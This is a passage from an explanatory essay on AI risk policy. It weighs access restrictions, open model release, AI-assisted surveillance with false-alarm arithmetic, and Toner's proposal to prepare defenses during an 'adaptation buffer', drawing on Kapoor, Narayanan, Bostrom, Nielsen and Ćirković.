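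Defenders of central control can answer that a few companies are much easier to supervise than millions of users. This is a good argument if the supervisors are independent and have access to the companies' work. But *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* warns that a closed environment creates more opportunities for silent failures than one where many outsiders can examine a model. The essay supports restrictions that are narrow and address specific, measurable risks. It also mentions an AI Futures Project plan to pause AI development with complete transparency about research, so control doesn't always require secrecy.

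The essay also describes a scenario in which a reasonable response to weak attackers makes governments more dangerous. A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does serious but limited damage. The US government panics and stops companies from releasing new models to the public, so only AI companies and national security agencies can use the best systems. Rumors spread about what these systems can do, and China begins its own secret program. Eventually one government believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

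Each step in this scenario is a guess, and many things could interrupt the sequence. But it shows how a government could reduce the danger from people who accept any cost while increasing the danger from leaders who expect to escape those costs. A threat model limited to terrorists would leave out the second effect.

### What it costs to assume the worst

Planning for the worst attacker whenever there is doubt can lead to strong safeguards that do harm of their own. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting how AI systems spread impedes beneficial uses as well as harmful ones, and that it becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced systems.

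Suppose that the tighter access in this example, which halved the chance of success for actors who accept catastrophic losses, also delays medical research that would have saved 1 million lives. In the milder version, the restriction prevents 500,000 deaths, half as many as the delay causes. In the severe version, it prevents 50 million, fifty times as many as the delay causes. Assuming the worst is therefore sometimes right, but anyone who does so should estimate the harm the restriction causes as well as its benefit.

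The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more worried about what such restrictions would do to government. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they set out three features that raise the bar for justifying a restriction:

- it responds to harm that someone predicts, rather than harm that has occurred;
- it limits people who are not responsible for the harm;
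- it relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of the normal process of making policy.

The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It imposed export controls, proposed that it should always have a way into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. It later gave up these restrictions, partly because of court rulings, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The officials were right that criminals would use encryption, but they failed to weigh properly how useful it would be to everybody else.

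The comparison with encryption has limits, because a criminal with an encrypted phone can't kill millions of people. Underestimating the danger of encryption would have been much less serious than underestimating the danger of AI could be. But Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions on AI would probably have to keep growing. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government might begin by restricting a few advanced models and end up deciding which models and research anyone may publish. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch a few large stocks. Eventually, they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

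### Surveillance and false suspicion

Looking for people with very rare intentions means suspecting many innocent people. Suppose 100 million people use an AI service and 100 of them are planning a catastrophic attack. If a monitoring system flags 90 of those 100 and one in every 1,000 innocent users, it produces about 100,000 false alarms, or roughly 1,100 for each plotter it flags.

Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of several great cities, the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To achieve even that ratio, the system in the example could flag at most about one innocent user in 11,000. Whether such errors are acceptable depends greatly on what happens to the people flagged. Asking a biology student to confirm her identity would be a minor burden to impose to prevent an attack, but jailing her would be a grave injustice.

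*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* proposes reducing the loss of privacy by having AI systems do the monitoring. They would follow clear rules on what to report, no person would have access to the data, and the company would strictly limit how long it kept the data. This would be much better than letting employees read private conversations, but there would still be false alarms, and users would have to trust that neither the company nor a government would quietly change the rules.

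*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that worldwide surveillance would probably do more harm than good unless people first found new ways to restrain governments. A government able to watch everybody would not have to use that power to stop pandemics, and might create them to stay in control. Instead, vaccines, protective equipment or better drugs could protect people directly.

One reader of that essay made the good objection that inventing a defense doesn't mean everyone has it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach people worldwide. The author replied that cost matters most, since a cheap enough vaccine could defeat a more expensive virus. That is plausible for some diseases, but even a cheap vaccine takes time to make and distribute.

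Nielsen also doubts that the benefits of the surveillance Bostrom describes would outweigh its harms, but he thinks people should look for a better version. He asks whether someone could design a system that detects catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of privacy and freedom, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance." He thinks existing systems could be much better, since most have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among organizations with different motives. He doesn't offer a design, and he is uneasy about any solution that gives more power to the people who build technology.

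Ćirković, who fears that surveillance would make more people want destruction, suggests two other measures: programs to draw people away from totalitarian ideologies, and a map of possible technologies that would show in advance which are the most dangerous. The map would not intrude on people's private lives, but it could help an attacker find those technologies, so governments might have to keep parts of it secret.

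### Preparing before dangerous abilities spread

Toner agrees that there are enough terrorists and other bad actors to assume that someone will attempt an attack, and that even one success could be catastrophic. But she disagrees that the answer is to keep dangerous models from them forever. She thinks governments should prepare during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in the best models and when it spreads to everyone else. They could strengthen the computer systems of power companies and hospitals, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring.

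Toner supports short delays in releasing models because they would give defenders more time. Her disagreement with people who want tighter restrictions is often smaller than it looks, since she finds that many of them, when pressed, want to hold back open releases for only a year or two.

Toner describes a buffer of months or years, while Kapoor and Narayanan think freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. A few months may be enough to repair software but not to build vaccine factories, so some preparation would have to start before anyone had seen the dangerous ability. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been bad at such preparation. It requires money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with a single order.

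Better defenses may also arrive too late. Toner says she doesn't like our chances if AI advances so fast that several new kinds of attack become possible within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. In that case, governments might need strict access limits for longer than she would like, and would have to closely monitor whoever still had access.
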